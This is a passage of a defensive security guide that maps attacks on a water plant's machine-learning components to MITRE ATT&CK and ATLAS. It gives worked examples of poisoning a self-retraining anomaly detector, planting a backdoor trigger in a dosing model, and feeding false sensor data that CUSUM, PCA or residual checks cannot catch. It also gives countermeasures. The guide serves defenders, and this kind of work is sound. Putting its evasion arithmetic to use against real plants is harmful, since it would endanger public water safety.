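A single attack may need several entries, so the team should break it into steps and describe each step in a sentence that says what the attacker changes, where and with what result. It can then work through four questions for each step and stop at the first yes:

1. Would the step be the same if the plant had no ML? If so, use the existing ATT&CK technique.
2. Does an ATT&CK technique fully describe the action, with the ML affecting only how the attacker carries it out? If so, use that technique and write an ML-specific procedure.
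3. Does the step depend on how a model learns or responds, in a way that ATLAS describes? If so, pair the ATT&CK technique with the ATLAS one.
4. Is an essential part of the step still missing? If so, record a local candidate technique.

An intruder who logs in to the plant's data gateway with the manufacturer's default password is using an existing technique, Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials in the ICS matrix. The login is more serious because the gateway feeds the ML components, but the technique and the main defence, changing the password, are the same as for any gateway.

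**ML-specific procedure.** An intruder takes over the dosing model's account on the SCADA server and sends the PLC a low chlorine setpoint. The ATT&CK technique is Unauthorized Message: Command Message. The procedure should record that the command comes from the model's account and looks like a routine automatic adjustment. Operators might not question it, but they could catch it by comparing each setpoint the PLC receives with the model's output log. The intruder has not interfered with the model itself, so the mapping doesn't need an ATLAS technique.

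If an intruder edits the dosing model's training set on the application server, the edit falls under Stored Data Manipulation in the Enterprise matrix. The matching ATLAS technique is *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020), which covers changes to training data or their labels that plant a weakness in the model. The team needs both entries because the signs appear in different places. File logs may show the edit, but its effect on the model appears only after training, perhaps weeks later and in the vendor's cloud.

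**Local candidate.** Suppose the anomaly detector raises an alarm when the residual for a tank's level exceeds 10 cm over ten minutes. It expects a rise of 5 cm. An intruder who controls the tank's drain valve opens it slightly, night after night, so that the tank loses 4 cm in each ten-minute period. The sensor correctly reports a rise of 1 cm, and the residual of 4 cm is too small for an alarm. If enough of these readings go into retraining, the new model will expect a rise of 1 cm. The intruder then opens the valve further, so that the tank loses 12 cm and the level falls by 7 cm:

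old model: |−7 − 5| = 12 cm, alarm

new model: |−7 − 1| = 8 cm, no alarm

The ICS matrix can describe the commands to the valve. The ATLAS technique Poison Training Data fits less well, because the water really left the tank and nobody altered a record or a label.

A team might still prefer to broaden the ATLAS technique to cover this case. The design paper suggests deciding by whether a proposed technique needs different detection and mitigation from the most similar existing technique, and whether defenders would treat it separately. Comparing the training set with the historian would expose an edited record but not the drained tank, because in that case the records would match. To detect the draining, the plant would have to compare its water balance over several weeks or check valve movements against the operators' instructions. This difference in detection is enough to justify a separate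 entry.

MITRE requires every ICS technique to have a name, identifier, tactic, description, data sources and assets. A local candidate should have the same fields, with an identifier, such as LOCAL-001, that nobody could mistake for an official one. It should also list the nearest official techniques and explain why they do not fit. The drain-valve attack is a thought experiment, so its evidence field should say "hypothetical" rather than "feasible", which would imply that someone had made it work. The list of candidates should stay short, because Alexander and colleagues warn that theoretical behaviour can distract defenders from more likely attacks.

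### Does the ICS matrix need new techniques?

The October 2026 release of ATT&CK added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to the Enterprise matrix. MITRE describes the release's new ICS techniques as covering execution and command-and-control. Plants that want to map attacks on ML to the ICS matrix therefore have to decide whether its existing techniques are good enough.

One argument for using the existing entries is that ATT&CK deliberately defines techniques broadly. An ICS technique can cover equipment from many vendors, and MITRE may broaden an old technique to include new behaviour. A technique that covers false sensor messages still applies when a model reads them. Adding a near-duplicate for ML could also lead two analysts to file the same event under different names. And without a documented attack on a plant's model, MITRE would have to use its discretion to include an unreported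 technique.

The argument for new entries is mostly about detection. A defender who looks up the ICS technique for a false message finds advice on messages, but may find nothing on checking a training set or testing a retrained model. There is also a precedent in D3FEND, which lists *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion* (DE-0003.12), a technique from outside ATT&CK and ATLAS. It covers poisoning models that monitor telemetry, radio signals or commands so that they treat an attacker's behaviour as normal. An attacker would want a similar effect on a plant's anomaly detector.

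For most attacks on the example plant, pairing ATT&CK with ATLAS already supplies the missing advice, so a new ICS technique would add little. A poisoned dosing model in automatic mode is harder to classify. The model sends a harmful setpoint from its own account, in the correct format and within the PLC's limits. Unauthorized Message: Command Message fits awkwardly because the model is authorised to send such commands. ICS Impact techniques can record the result, but Impair Process Control should have an entry for the attacker's method, which is to corrupt a trusted component that controls the process.

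A plant or vendor with evidence of such an attack could submit it to ATLAS first. ATLAS accepts research results, and Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies. A documented incident that affected a physical process would make a much stronger case for adding the attack to the ICS matrix.

### "Defending OT with ATT&CK"

Teams can start from an existing merger of the two ATT&CK matrices, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense produced with partners including Siemens and Booz Allen Hamilton in a project called "Defending OT with ATT&CK". *Guarding the Grid* (Garcia Gonzalez and Bergeron, 2024) describes the project's five-step method: identify the attack surface, compile sources, define selection criteria, select techniques for each asset, and build the collection.

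In the 2024 version of the project's reference architecture, nine of the 20 assets were hybrids, meaning that techniques from more than one part of ATT&CK applied to them. For example, an attacker can exploit both the operating system and the control software of an operator screen running on Windows. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Collection* draws on the Enterprise and ICS matrices, ATT&CK's cloud and container data, and past attacks on OT.

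The combined collection has 251 techniques and 441 sub-techniques. The team used ATT&CK v15, in which the ICS matrix had no sub-techniques, so all 441 came from other parts of ATT&CK. With 692 entries, the collection is more useful to a small waterworks as a source to select from than as a checklist.

The project did not include ATLAS, but its method could with only small changes. For the example plant, the attack surface in step 1 would be the ML inventory and the ordinary equipment list. In step 2, the team would add ATLAS and look at the campaigns against US water utilities that MITRE included in ATT&CK v20. The selection criteria in step 3 could exclude techniques for platforms the plant doesn't have, such as agentic AI, and require a closer look at any component that can change a setpoint. The team would complete step 4 by answering the four questions above. In step 5, the plant could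 use ATT&CK Workbench, the free MITRE tool that the Center used to build and edit its collection.

### Keeping track of versions

A mapping can go out of date without any change at the plant. In April 2026, ATT&CK v19 revoked nine ICS techniques and replaced them with sub-techniques, according to MITRE:

| Revoked technique | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Block Command Message | Block Operational Technology Message: Command Message |
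| Block Reporting Message | Block Operational Technology Message: Reporting Message |
| Block Serial COM | Block Communications: Serial COM |
| Default Credentials | Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials |
| Hardcoded Credentials | Insecure Credentials: Hardcoded Credentials |
| Module Firmware | Modify Firmware: Module Firmware |
| System Firmware | Modify Firmware: System Firmware |
| Spoof Reporting Message | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message |
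| Unauthorized Command Message | Unauthorized Message: Command Message |

Industroyer's commands to circuit breakers, for example, now come under the last of these replacements. A spreadsheet that still uses the old name may not match newer threat reports or detection rules. The team can easily update revoked techniques because MITRE names a replacement for each. Deprecated techniques take more work because MITRE retires them without a replacement, so someone has to choose a new entry.

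Techniques also move between tactics. The 2020 design paper puts Program Download, in which an attacker changes a controller's running program, under Impair Process Control. MITRE's *April 2026 ICS Updates* (2026), a data file for v19, lists its new sub-techniques under Lateral Movement. The same file lists both kinds of Unauthorized Message under Evasion as well as Impair Process Control. If a plant counts its defences by tactic, an update could change the totals even though the defences stayed the same.

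The catalogues also update at different times. ATT&CK v19 split the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but the July release of ATLAS still had a Defense Evasion tactic linked to the old ATT&CK one. Software that joins the two catalogues by tactic could lose or misplace the techniques under that tactic. ATLAS is growing quickly. CyberDefenders counted 33 case studies in September 2025 and 57 in May 2026, and by July the case study numbering had reached 0066.

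Each mapping should therefore record the ATT&CK matrix and version, the ATLAS release and the date. MITRE's *Version History* explains that main releases raise the first number in ATT&CK's version, while smaller ones mostly correct errors and raise the second. An entry for the poisoned training set might read "Enterprise v20.1, Stored Data Manipulation; ATLAS 2026.07, AML.T0020". After each main ATT&CK release, the team should update its mappings and check whether any local candidate now has an official equivalent. A small plant could reasonably check ATLAS every quarter, or sooner if a serious AI incident calls for it.

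### What other frameworks would add

Using STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, a team considers six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team can apply it to each step in the dosing model's data flow before anyone reports an attack. Repudiation, which means being able to deny an action, is useful to consider for training data. For example, the team can check whether the plant could prove who deleted a week of readings during cleaning. STRIDE doesn't show which threats attackers favour, so the team still needs ATT&CK and ATLAS to describe them in detail.

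IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. As the Center for Threat-Informed Defense explains in an example, the standards group systems with the same security level into zones and use conduits to restrict the data flows between zones. The operator of the example plant would define a conduit for model files from the vendor's cloud and decide who may send them, in what format and to which server. The conduit can block files from other senders, but a poisoned model from the real vendor could still pass through it.

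MITRE's EMB3D is a threat model for embedded devices such as PLCs and motor drives. It links a device's properties, such as whether it accepts firmware updates, to possible threats and mitigations. It would help most with a device that has a built-in model, like the motor drive that predicts its own wear. The manufacturer is better placed to do this analysis than a small waterworks, which could ask for the results when it buys the drive.

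## Mapping attacks on training data, retraining and model supply

An attacker can corrupt a model before the plant first switches it on, or between one version and the next. The example plant has five places where this could happen. Applying the four questions from the decision rule to each one gives these mappings:

| Where | ICS matrix | Enterprise matrix | ATLAS | What the entries leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
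| Readings in the historian | Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message, if the false reading comes from the field | Stored Data Manipulation, if the intruder edits the database | Poison Training Data | How far the readings shift the model, and how soon |
| Labels and maintenance records | None | Stored Data Manipulation | Poison Training Data; AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | False entries that an authorised person makes in the normal way |
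| Training environment | None | Exploit Public-Facing Application; Valid Accounts | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Anything the plant itself could observe |
| Model store | None | Valid Accounts; Stored Data Manipulation | Manipulate AI Model; AI Supply Chain Compromise: Container Registry | What the replaced model has permission to control |
| Vendor updates | Supply Chain Compromise; Modify Firmware, if the model is part of a device's firmware | Supply Chain Compromise | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model; Unsafe AI Artifacts | The physical effect of a model that runs normally but gives wrong answers |

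The ICS matrix has entries only for the points where readings leave the field and where an update arrives. Everything in between happens on servers that the plant may not own.

### False readings and a detector that retrains itself

A false reading can enter the historian from a sensor or gateway, or an intruder can edit a stored value. The team can detect an edit by comparing the historian with another copy of the data, but a false reading from a sensor will be the same in every copy.

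Poison Training Data is the closest ATLAS technique, but it doesn't fit perfectly because MITRE describes a hidden weakness that a trigger in the input activates later. An attacker who gradually changes what a detector treats as normal, as in the drain-valve attack, doesn't need a trigger.

Suppose the anomaly detector also watches how much water the town draws from one tank at night, since a high flow could mean a burst pipe. The detector keeps a baseline, *b*, which starts at 40 cubic metres an hour, and raises an alarm if a reading is more than 4 units from it. If a week passes without an alarm, the detector takes 10% of its new baseline from that week's average reading, *x*:

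new *b* = 0.9 × *b* + 0.1 × *x*

An intruder who controls the flow meter's signal reports a flow 3 units above the current baseline. This is too small a difference to cause an alarm, so the false readings go into the update:

new *b* = 0.9 × *b* + 0.1 × (*b* + 3) = *b* + 0.3

After ten weeks the baseline has risen by 3 units, to 43. The detector originally raised an alarm at any flow above 44 but now accepts flows up to 47, so it would miss a leak of 6 units.

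The rule against learning from weeks with alarms limits only the speed of the attack. The intruder can move the baseline by at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units a week, and must also know roughly where the baseline is and raise the false readings along with it. Holding the readings at 43 would move the baseline by only about 2 units in ten weeks, because the gap between the readings and the baseline shrinks as the baseline rises.

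The plant stops the attack by keeping the original baseline of 40 as a fixed reference and suspending updates if a new baseline would differ from it by more than 1 unit. The baseline reaches 40.9 after three weeks. The fourth update would raise it to 41.2, so the detector keeps it at 40.9 and flags the change for an engineer to investigate. By then the meter is overstating the flow by 3.9 units. Over an eight-hour night, that should leave the 200-square-metre tank about 16 cm fuller than the meter readings imply. The engineer can check for this difference with the level sensor, unless the intruder controls that too.

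A cap on change also works if it applies to the total change since an engineer last approved the baseline. A weekly cap of 0.1 units would only slow the intruder, from ten weeks to 30, and a weekly cap of 0.5 would have no effect. Both controls will sometimes stop legitimate updates, for example after the town builds new houses. If engineers then approve each new reference without checking it, the intruder can continue the attack 1 unit at a time.

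### Experiments on retraining

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) was the first paper to demonstrate poisoning of a neural-network detector that retrains on a plant's recent data. The detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings. It reconstructs unfamiliar readings poorly, which produces large residuals. The simulated attacker supplied readings that moved step by step from normal towards a planned attack without setting off an alarm.

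The data came from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The researchers chose seven attacks that falsified tank levels, such as reporting a low level so that a tank overflows. The recordings did not include the true levels during these attacks, so the researchers recreated the attacks using normal data. They tested each attack against detectors that examined sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings.

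The simpler of the two poisoning methods hid the attack in 25 of the 28 combinations, using 1 to 39 poisoning samples, each a stretch of false readings. The other method, which calculates how each sample will change the retrained network, succeeded in 20. Many of the attacks needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained, which would give operators time to notice.

Lower alarm thresholds and longer sequences both made poisoning harder. The threshold result matches the flow-meter example, where a narrower alarm band slows the intruder. Using two detectors together also made poisoning harder. On artificial data, the largest attack took 8 samples against a detector with short sequences, 5 against one with long sequences and 62 against the pair.

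The attack required control of one sensor's signal, which is realistic for many plants. A sensor may be far from the control room, in a place much easier to enter than the building with the PLC. Kravchik and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, including its learned parameters and retraining frequency. At the example plant, that information is on the application server behind the firewall, so the attacker would also have to break in there. The PLC also receives the false readings, so the poisoning may disturb the process well before the planned attack. The researchers worked with recorded data and noted that their algorithms were too slow to poison a detector in real time.

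The example plant's dosing model is a more serious target than its detector because it can change a setpoint. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) examines a related case, in which engineers design a controller from collected data and an attacker alters the data as they arrive. The attacker tries to avoid changing the Mahalanobis distance, a common anomaly score that measures how far a set of readings *x* is from the average *μ*:

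*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

The matrix Σ describes how the readings normally vary together. Many different readings have the same score. With two sensors, pairs of readings with the same score form an ellipse around the average, so moving a pair along it leaves *D* unchanged. In the paper, the altered data led to a controller that could severely destabilise the control loop, and the anomaly score did not reveal the alteration.

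This attack requires access to a point where several readings pass together. An intruder on the example plant's data gateway would have that access, but an intruder at a single sensor would have far fewer ways to change the data without changing the score. The plant should therefore also check the data against physical relationships, such as the balance between flows and tank levels, before training a control model on them.

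### Labels and maintenance records

The example plant's data engineer uses maintenance tickets to decide which odd readings to delete as sensor faults. If nobody files a ticket, the readings stay in and the detector learns that they are normal. Anyone who can file or close a ticket can therefore influence which readings the detector learns to treat as normal.

Stored Data Manipulation clearly covers an intruder who edits the ticket database. It fits less well if a contractor uses a valid account to close a ticket as "routine test, no fault". MITRE includes attacks on labeling in AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data and gives the example of an outside labeling service. A maintenance contractor can do the same damage, but a team looking for labels may overlook maintenance tickets.

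*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of attack data among the normal training data. The researchers trained 11 kinds of detector on SWaT data, adding attack records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal ones. They chose the attack records at random or for their similarity to the average normal record. In a third set of tests, they added random noise to some normal records instead.

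They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. These are the results for six of the detectors:

| Detector | Basis for judging a reading | F1 with clean training data | Largest drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of a sequence of 30 records | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Isolation compared with nearby records | 0.876 | 0.660 |
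| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of a single record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Reconstruction from a few linear patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate it from other records | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Contamination with just 1% randomly chosen attack records cut the LSTM autoencoder's score from 0.881 to 0.440 and the local outlier factor's from 0.876 to 0.398. For most of the detectors, 1% was roughly 2,800 records, or about 46 minutes of readings. Noise had little effect, although the researchers tested only one noise level.

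A plant that chose by clean F1 alone would pick one of the more fragile detectors. PCA's clean F1 is 0.068 lower than the best detector's, but its F1 barely changes under contamination. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for the LSTM autoencoder, so a small waterworks could retrain and test it often.

The drops may be larger than a plant would see with a new attack. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so neighbouring seconds of the same attack could end up in both the training and test data. A detector that looks for similar training records would then find close matches for the test attacks. The results are most relevant to an attacker who repeats an attack that the plant has already recorded as normal. On the other hand, Ozbek and colleagues set each alarm threshold using clean data with labeled attacks, which few waterworks have, so a real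 plant might set its thresholds less well.

The experiment's hypothetical attacker could change the training data and knew the general method, but couldn't touch the test data or the running detector. At the example plant, the data engineer has this access, as does anyone who takes over the export job's account. Contamination can also happen without an attacker. Ozbek and colleagues mention missing labels, misaligned time windows and careless merging of exported files.

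### The training environment

If an attack happens in the vendor's cloud, the plant may see no sign of it until the finished model arrives. Enterprise techniques describe how an intruder gets in, while AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software covers tampering with the software used for training. In one case MITRE cites, between December 25 and 30, 2022, attackers compromised a package required by the nightly builds of PyTorch, a widely used ML library.

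Attackers can also exploit flaws in genuine ML software. MLflow is an open-source platform for developing and managing models. According to the CVE Program's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-64849, versions before 3.15.0 let an attacker who hasn't logged in send requests through the server to internal systems and read the replies. The CVE Program, which keeps a public register of software flaws, published the record on August 17, 2026, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In its part of the record, CISA marks exploitation as "active" and reports adding the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on August 19.

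The security company watchTowr warned that attackers were using the flaw to steal cloud credentials and other secrets, SecurityWeek reported. The attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. The CVE record does not mention altered models or industrial victims, so the case is evidence of attacks on ML infrastructure but not of poisoning.

Under the decision rule, mapping the theft requires only Enterprise techniques. It isn't an AI Supply Chain Compromise, since the software was genuine. ATLAS is needed if the intruder uses the credentials to change a training set or model. MITRE notes that stolen credentials may give an attacker write access to such files.

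The example plant cannot patch its vendor's server, but it can ask the vendor whether it ran an affected version that outsiders could reach, whether it has replaced the exposed credentials, and which models it has trained or released since the exposure began. The plant should hold back any new model until it has the answers.

Trend Micro, a security company, contributed an ATLAS case study, AML.CS0028, that describes a possible attack on a model's development pipeline through cloud and container systems. The company says it based the study on a real-world scenario. A vendor could use the study as a test exercise, but it is weaker evidence of how often such attacks happen than a recorded incident would be.

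A vendor with many customers might use federated learning, in which each plant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency, CISA and four other agencies, lists this among techniques for protecting privacy. However, federated learning also prevents the vendor from checking the readings behind each change.

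Suppose the vendor averages the changes from ten plants. An intruder at one plant controls a tenth of the result, but could compensate by sending a change ten times too large. If the vendor limits the size of each plant's contribution, the intruder has to work more slowly, as in the flow-meter example. The attack requires access to only one plant, so the example plant would depend partly on the security of nine others it may know nothing about.

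### Model files and vendor updates

An intruder who replaces the dosing model's file in the vendor's store is using the Manipulate AI Model technique. If the vendor distributes the model in a container, a package that also includes the software to run it, the intruder could overwrite the container and keep its name, so that any system downloading it by name would receive the intruder's version.

A model file can be dangerous even if nobody uses the model's output. MITRE notes that loading a model often means running code saved in the file. If that code is malicious, the engineer who installs the dosing model could give an attacker a foothold on the application server at level 3. Advisory mode would not prevent this, because it limits only what the model's output can do. The plant can reduce the risk by asking for a format that contains no executable code and by first loading each new file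 on an isolated test machine.

The ATLAS technique Unsafe AI Artifacts also covers files supplied with a model, such as those that prepare its inputs or process its outputs. Suppose the dosing software divides the cloudiness reading by 10, a number set in one of these files. If an intruder changes the 10 to 100, the model will receive a value typical of an almost clear river and may recommend too little chlorine. The model file, and therefore its hash, would be unchanged.

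**Backdoors.** The vendor's model might dose correctly except after the water temperature reads 11.3, 11.1 and 11.3 °C in succession, when it would output a dose of 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, the lowest the PLC accepts. Tests on a year of past readings would probably miss the backdoor unless the readings included that sequence. One intruder would rarely have access to both the vendor's cloud and the plant's temperature sensor, although a well-resourced group might.

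An attacker without access to the sensor could choose a condition that will eventually occur naturally in the river, such as very cold, cloudy water after snow melts. This is closer to ordinary targeted poisoning than to a backdoor. The plant has a better chance of finding it, because engineers can test the new model on readings from past floods. They can also compare each recommended dose with the dose from the PLC's simple flow-based method, which may expose either attack even if no one knows the trigger.

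Some models arrive inside other products. A motor drive that predicts its own wear, for example, may receive its model in a firmware update. An unauthorised change to that model would then fit the ICS technique Modify Firmware. The plant would probably have no separate model file to test or hash, so it would have to rely on the manufacturer's firmware checks and its own observations of how the drive behaves after an update.

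CISA and its partners advise operators to test AI systems on non-production equipment first, and to maintain a known good state so they can tell when to restore from a backup. For the dosing model, the backup should include the previous approved model and its supporting files. Restoring them removes a bad model but not bad training data, so the next retraining could bring the problem back. ATLAS lists poisoned data under its Persistence tactic, as something attackers may leave behind to keep their access. The plant should therefore keep an earlier training set as well as the earlier model.

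### Provenance and signed models

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed them. The NSA guide recommends keeping this record in a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones. It also recommends digital signatures. A signature links a file's hash to the holder of a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A hash alone gives less protection because an intruder who replaces a file may be able to replace its published hash too.

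The guide's advice on signatures is mainly about datasets, but the same method works for model files. The example plant could use it like this:

1. The export job signs each set of readings it takes from the historian.
2. The data engineer saves the cleaned data as a new version, records the reason for every deletion and signs it.
3. The training job checks both signatures and stops if either is wrong. The NSA guide calls for a full audit of the database if its check fails.
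4. The vendor signs the finished model together with its supporting files and the hash of the training set.
5. Before installing the model, the plant's engineer checks the vendor's signature and compares the training set's hash with the plant's own record.

The public key for step 5 should reach the plant separately from the model. Otherwise, an intruder in the model store could supply a false model and a false key together.

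These checks would catch an intruder who edits an exported training set or replaces the model in the store, but not the false flow readings, because the export job signs whatever is in the historian. Few field sensors can sign their own readings, so the plant has to trust the path from the sensors to the historian or check it by other means. If a contractor files a false ticket, a signature would identify the contractor but not reveal that the ticket is false.

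A valid signature or matching hash does not rule out earlier poisoning, and an intruder may have stolen the signing key. Vendors should keep that key away from their training servers, since an attack like the one on MLflow could expose secrets there. The hash in step 4 only identifies the training set the vendor says it used, and the plant can't confirm that claim without repeating the training.

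The NSA guide also suggests screening data for anomalies before training. This should catch crude changes, but the attackers in the retraining and controller experiments designed their data to pass such tests. A fixed reference and independent measurements would be more useful against such attacks.

The guide recommends signature standards that resist attacks by quantum computers. This matters more in OT than in an office because equipment that a plant buys now may still be checking signatures in 10 to 15 years. A small waterworks that cannot run a signed ledger could start by saving a hash of each export and each approved model on storage that the application server cannot write to. Staff could then tell if a file had changed and stop the next retraining, although the hashes would not prove who changed it.

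## Mapping attacks on real-time inference

An attacker who cannot reach a model's training data may still be able to change the readings the model receives in operation. At the example plant, a false tank level or cloudiness reading would affect the next output of the anomaly detector or the dosing model, so the attacker wouldn't have to wait for retraining. NIST calls this evasion. Researchers studying industrial plants often call it concealment when the false readings hide a process disturbance from a detector.

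### How a residual detector works

To calculate the residual *r*, a detector needs an expected value for each reading. Some detectors predict this value from earlier readings and control commands. Others, such as autoencoders, reconstruct it from the current readings.

A single-step test, which compares each residual with a threshold, misses small errors that persist. A running sum can catch them:

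*S* = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *d*)

This test, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*. Subtracting the allowance *d* at every step keeps ordinary sensor noise from building up into an alarm. Engineers set *d* slightly above the average size of the residual in normal operation.

Suppose the plant's detector checks the tank level once a minute, with *d* = 0.5 cm and *τ* = 5 cm. If the reported level changes by 1 cm less than predicted every minute, *S* grows by 0.5 cm a minute and the alarm sounds in the eleventh minute. A single-step test with a threshold of 2 cm would not detect this.

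### Filling the tank without an alarm

An attacker who knows *d* can stay within it. With the same flows as before, 300 cubic metres an hour in and 240 out, the level rises by 0.5 cm a minute. An intruder who controls the level sensor's signal holds the reading still. Leaving out noise, the detector makes the same calculation every minute. It starts from the last reported level, predicts a rise of 0.5 cm and compares this with a reported rise of zero:

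|*r*| = |0 − 0.5| = 0.5 cm

*S* = max(0, 0 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 0

After an hour the reading is 30 cm below the true level, and *S* is still zero. The PLC receives the same false reading and leaves the inlet open. If the tank started with 60 cm of headroom, it is full after two hours. A float switch 20 cm below the rim would trip after 80 minutes, provided its signal doesn't pass through anything the intruder controls.

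The intruder could widen the gap slightly faster by also using up the threshold. The largest gap that raises no alarm after *n* minutes is *τ* + *n* × *d*, which is 35 cm after the first hour. Over a long attack, *d* therefore matters much more than *τ*, but the plant can't reduce *d* below the normal noise without frequent false alarms. The noise doesn't necessarily limit the intruder, because someone who replaces the whole signal can leave it out.

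This detector is weak because it predicts each level from the previous reported one, so it uses one false value to judge the next. The plant could add a check on the water balance over two hours. If each flow meter is accurate to 1%, their combined error is at most 5.4 cubic metres an hour, or 5.4 cm of water in the tank over two hours. A threshold of 10 cm would allow for meter errors and still expose the frozen reading within about half an hour. To avoid the alarm, the intruder would have to falsify a flow meter as well or let the gap between the reported and actual levels grow much more slowly.

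### False data that leave the residual unchanged

Some false data cannot be caught by any test on the residual. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for the method that grid control centres use to estimate the state of a network from its meters. In the linear version of the method,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* the unknown state of the grid, *e* the meter errors and *H* a matrix that depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre calculates the best estimate *x̂* and raises an alarm if the residual *z* − *Hx̂* is too large.

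Suppose an attacker adds false data *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any error the attacker wants in the estimate. The estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

This is the same as before the attack, so changing the threshold makes no difference.

For example, suppose two level sensors in one tank both read 300 cm, and the estimate is their average. If an intruder lowers one reading by 20 cm, the estimate falls to 290 cm and the residuals are −10 and +10 cm, which should raise an alarm. If the intruder lowers both by 20 cm, the estimate falls to 280 cm and both residuals are zero.

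Liu and colleagues tested the attack on simulated grids. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to compromise only 10 to put a chosen error into one part of the estimate. The attacker also had to know *H*, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to obtain. The attack fails if it requires changing a meter that the attacker cannot reach, so a few well-protected meters can rule out many attacks.

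The attacker in *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) sits between the plant and its controller and starts without a model of either. The attacker intercepts and alters signals in both directions to gradually learn how the system responds, then steers it towards a harmful target. The method assumes a linear process, which is a common approximation near a setpoint, so it may work less well on strongly nonlinear processes such as pH control.

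The proof also applies to PCA detectors. If the false data consist only of the linear patterns that PCA uses, the reconstruction changes by the same amount as the readings, so the residual does not change. PCA was among the most robust detectors when Ozbek and colleagues contaminated the training data, but a plant that chooses it for that reason still has to protect the live readings.

### Experiments with concealment

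An attacker can insert false readings at two points, as *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) explains. False readings inserted between the sensor and the controller mislead both the controller and the detector, so they can disturb the process on their own. Those inserted between the controller and the detector only hide what is happening, and the attacker must disturb the process in some other way. At the example plant, the first point is the link from the level sensor to the PLC, and the second is the data gateway.

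*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the detector, including its thresholds. This attacker always stays just below the threshold, so every detector's detection rate is zero. The paper therefore compares detectors by how far an undetected attacker could move the process in a given time and by the average time between false alarms.

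Some of their experiments used SWaT, the scaled-down treatment plant in Singapore. In one stage, a PLC doses the water with acid, and a pH below 5 would damage membranes and pipes. Even when the detector used a running-sum test, the attacker could push the pH below 5 in under three minutes if the detector's model was linear. The most detailed nonlinear model extended this to more than five minutes but did not stop the attack.

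The results for a water tank were more encouraging. The tank would overflow if the water rose 30 cm above the level at which the PLC closed the inlet. With a single-step test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. The running sum prevented a spill at a setting that produced one false alarm about every 170 minutes. That is still more than eight false alarms a day from a single tank, and operators of a small plant might soon start to ignore them.

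Urbina and colleagues also recorded traffic at a large US water facility with more than 100 controllers. When an attacker controlled one of two signals in that data, models that used the relationship between the signals limited the attacker better than models of each signal alone.

**Attackers with partial access.** *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019; presented at a conference in 2020) examines what an attacker can do with access to only some of the readings. The researchers attacked an autoencoder using BATADAL, a dataset from a simulated water network with 43 variables, and WADI, a dataset from a real testbed with 82 readings a second in this experiment.

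The study tested three attack methods. In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded on a normal day. In the search method, the attacker knows exactly how the detector works and repeatedly adjusts the reading with the largest residual until the detector would report no attack. In the learned method, the attacker doesn't know the detector's design, but records normal readings and trains another autoencoder to make abnormal readings look like them.

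The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attack readings it flags. "One PLC" means the attacker can change only the readings that pass through one controller.

| Method | BATADAL, all readings | BATADAL, one PLC | WADI, all readings | WADI, one PLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Search | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
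| Learned | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The search method reduced recall to 0.12 when the attacker could change only four of the 82 WADI readings. The learned method needed little data to train, and 16 hours of normal WADI readings were enough for it to reduce recall to 0.24 when the attacker could change every reading.

Partial replay often made attacks easier to detect. When the attacker replayed 25 of the 43 BATADAL variables, recall rose from 0.60 to 0.94, because the old values were inconsistent with the live ones. Erba and colleagues concluded that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. The full results in Erba's doctoral thesis include exceptions. Replaying three well-chosen WADI readings reduced recall to 0.40, and replaying the readings from one PLC in BATADAL reduced it to 0.36. A plant may therefore be vulnerable to replay even when an intruder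 controls only a few sensors.

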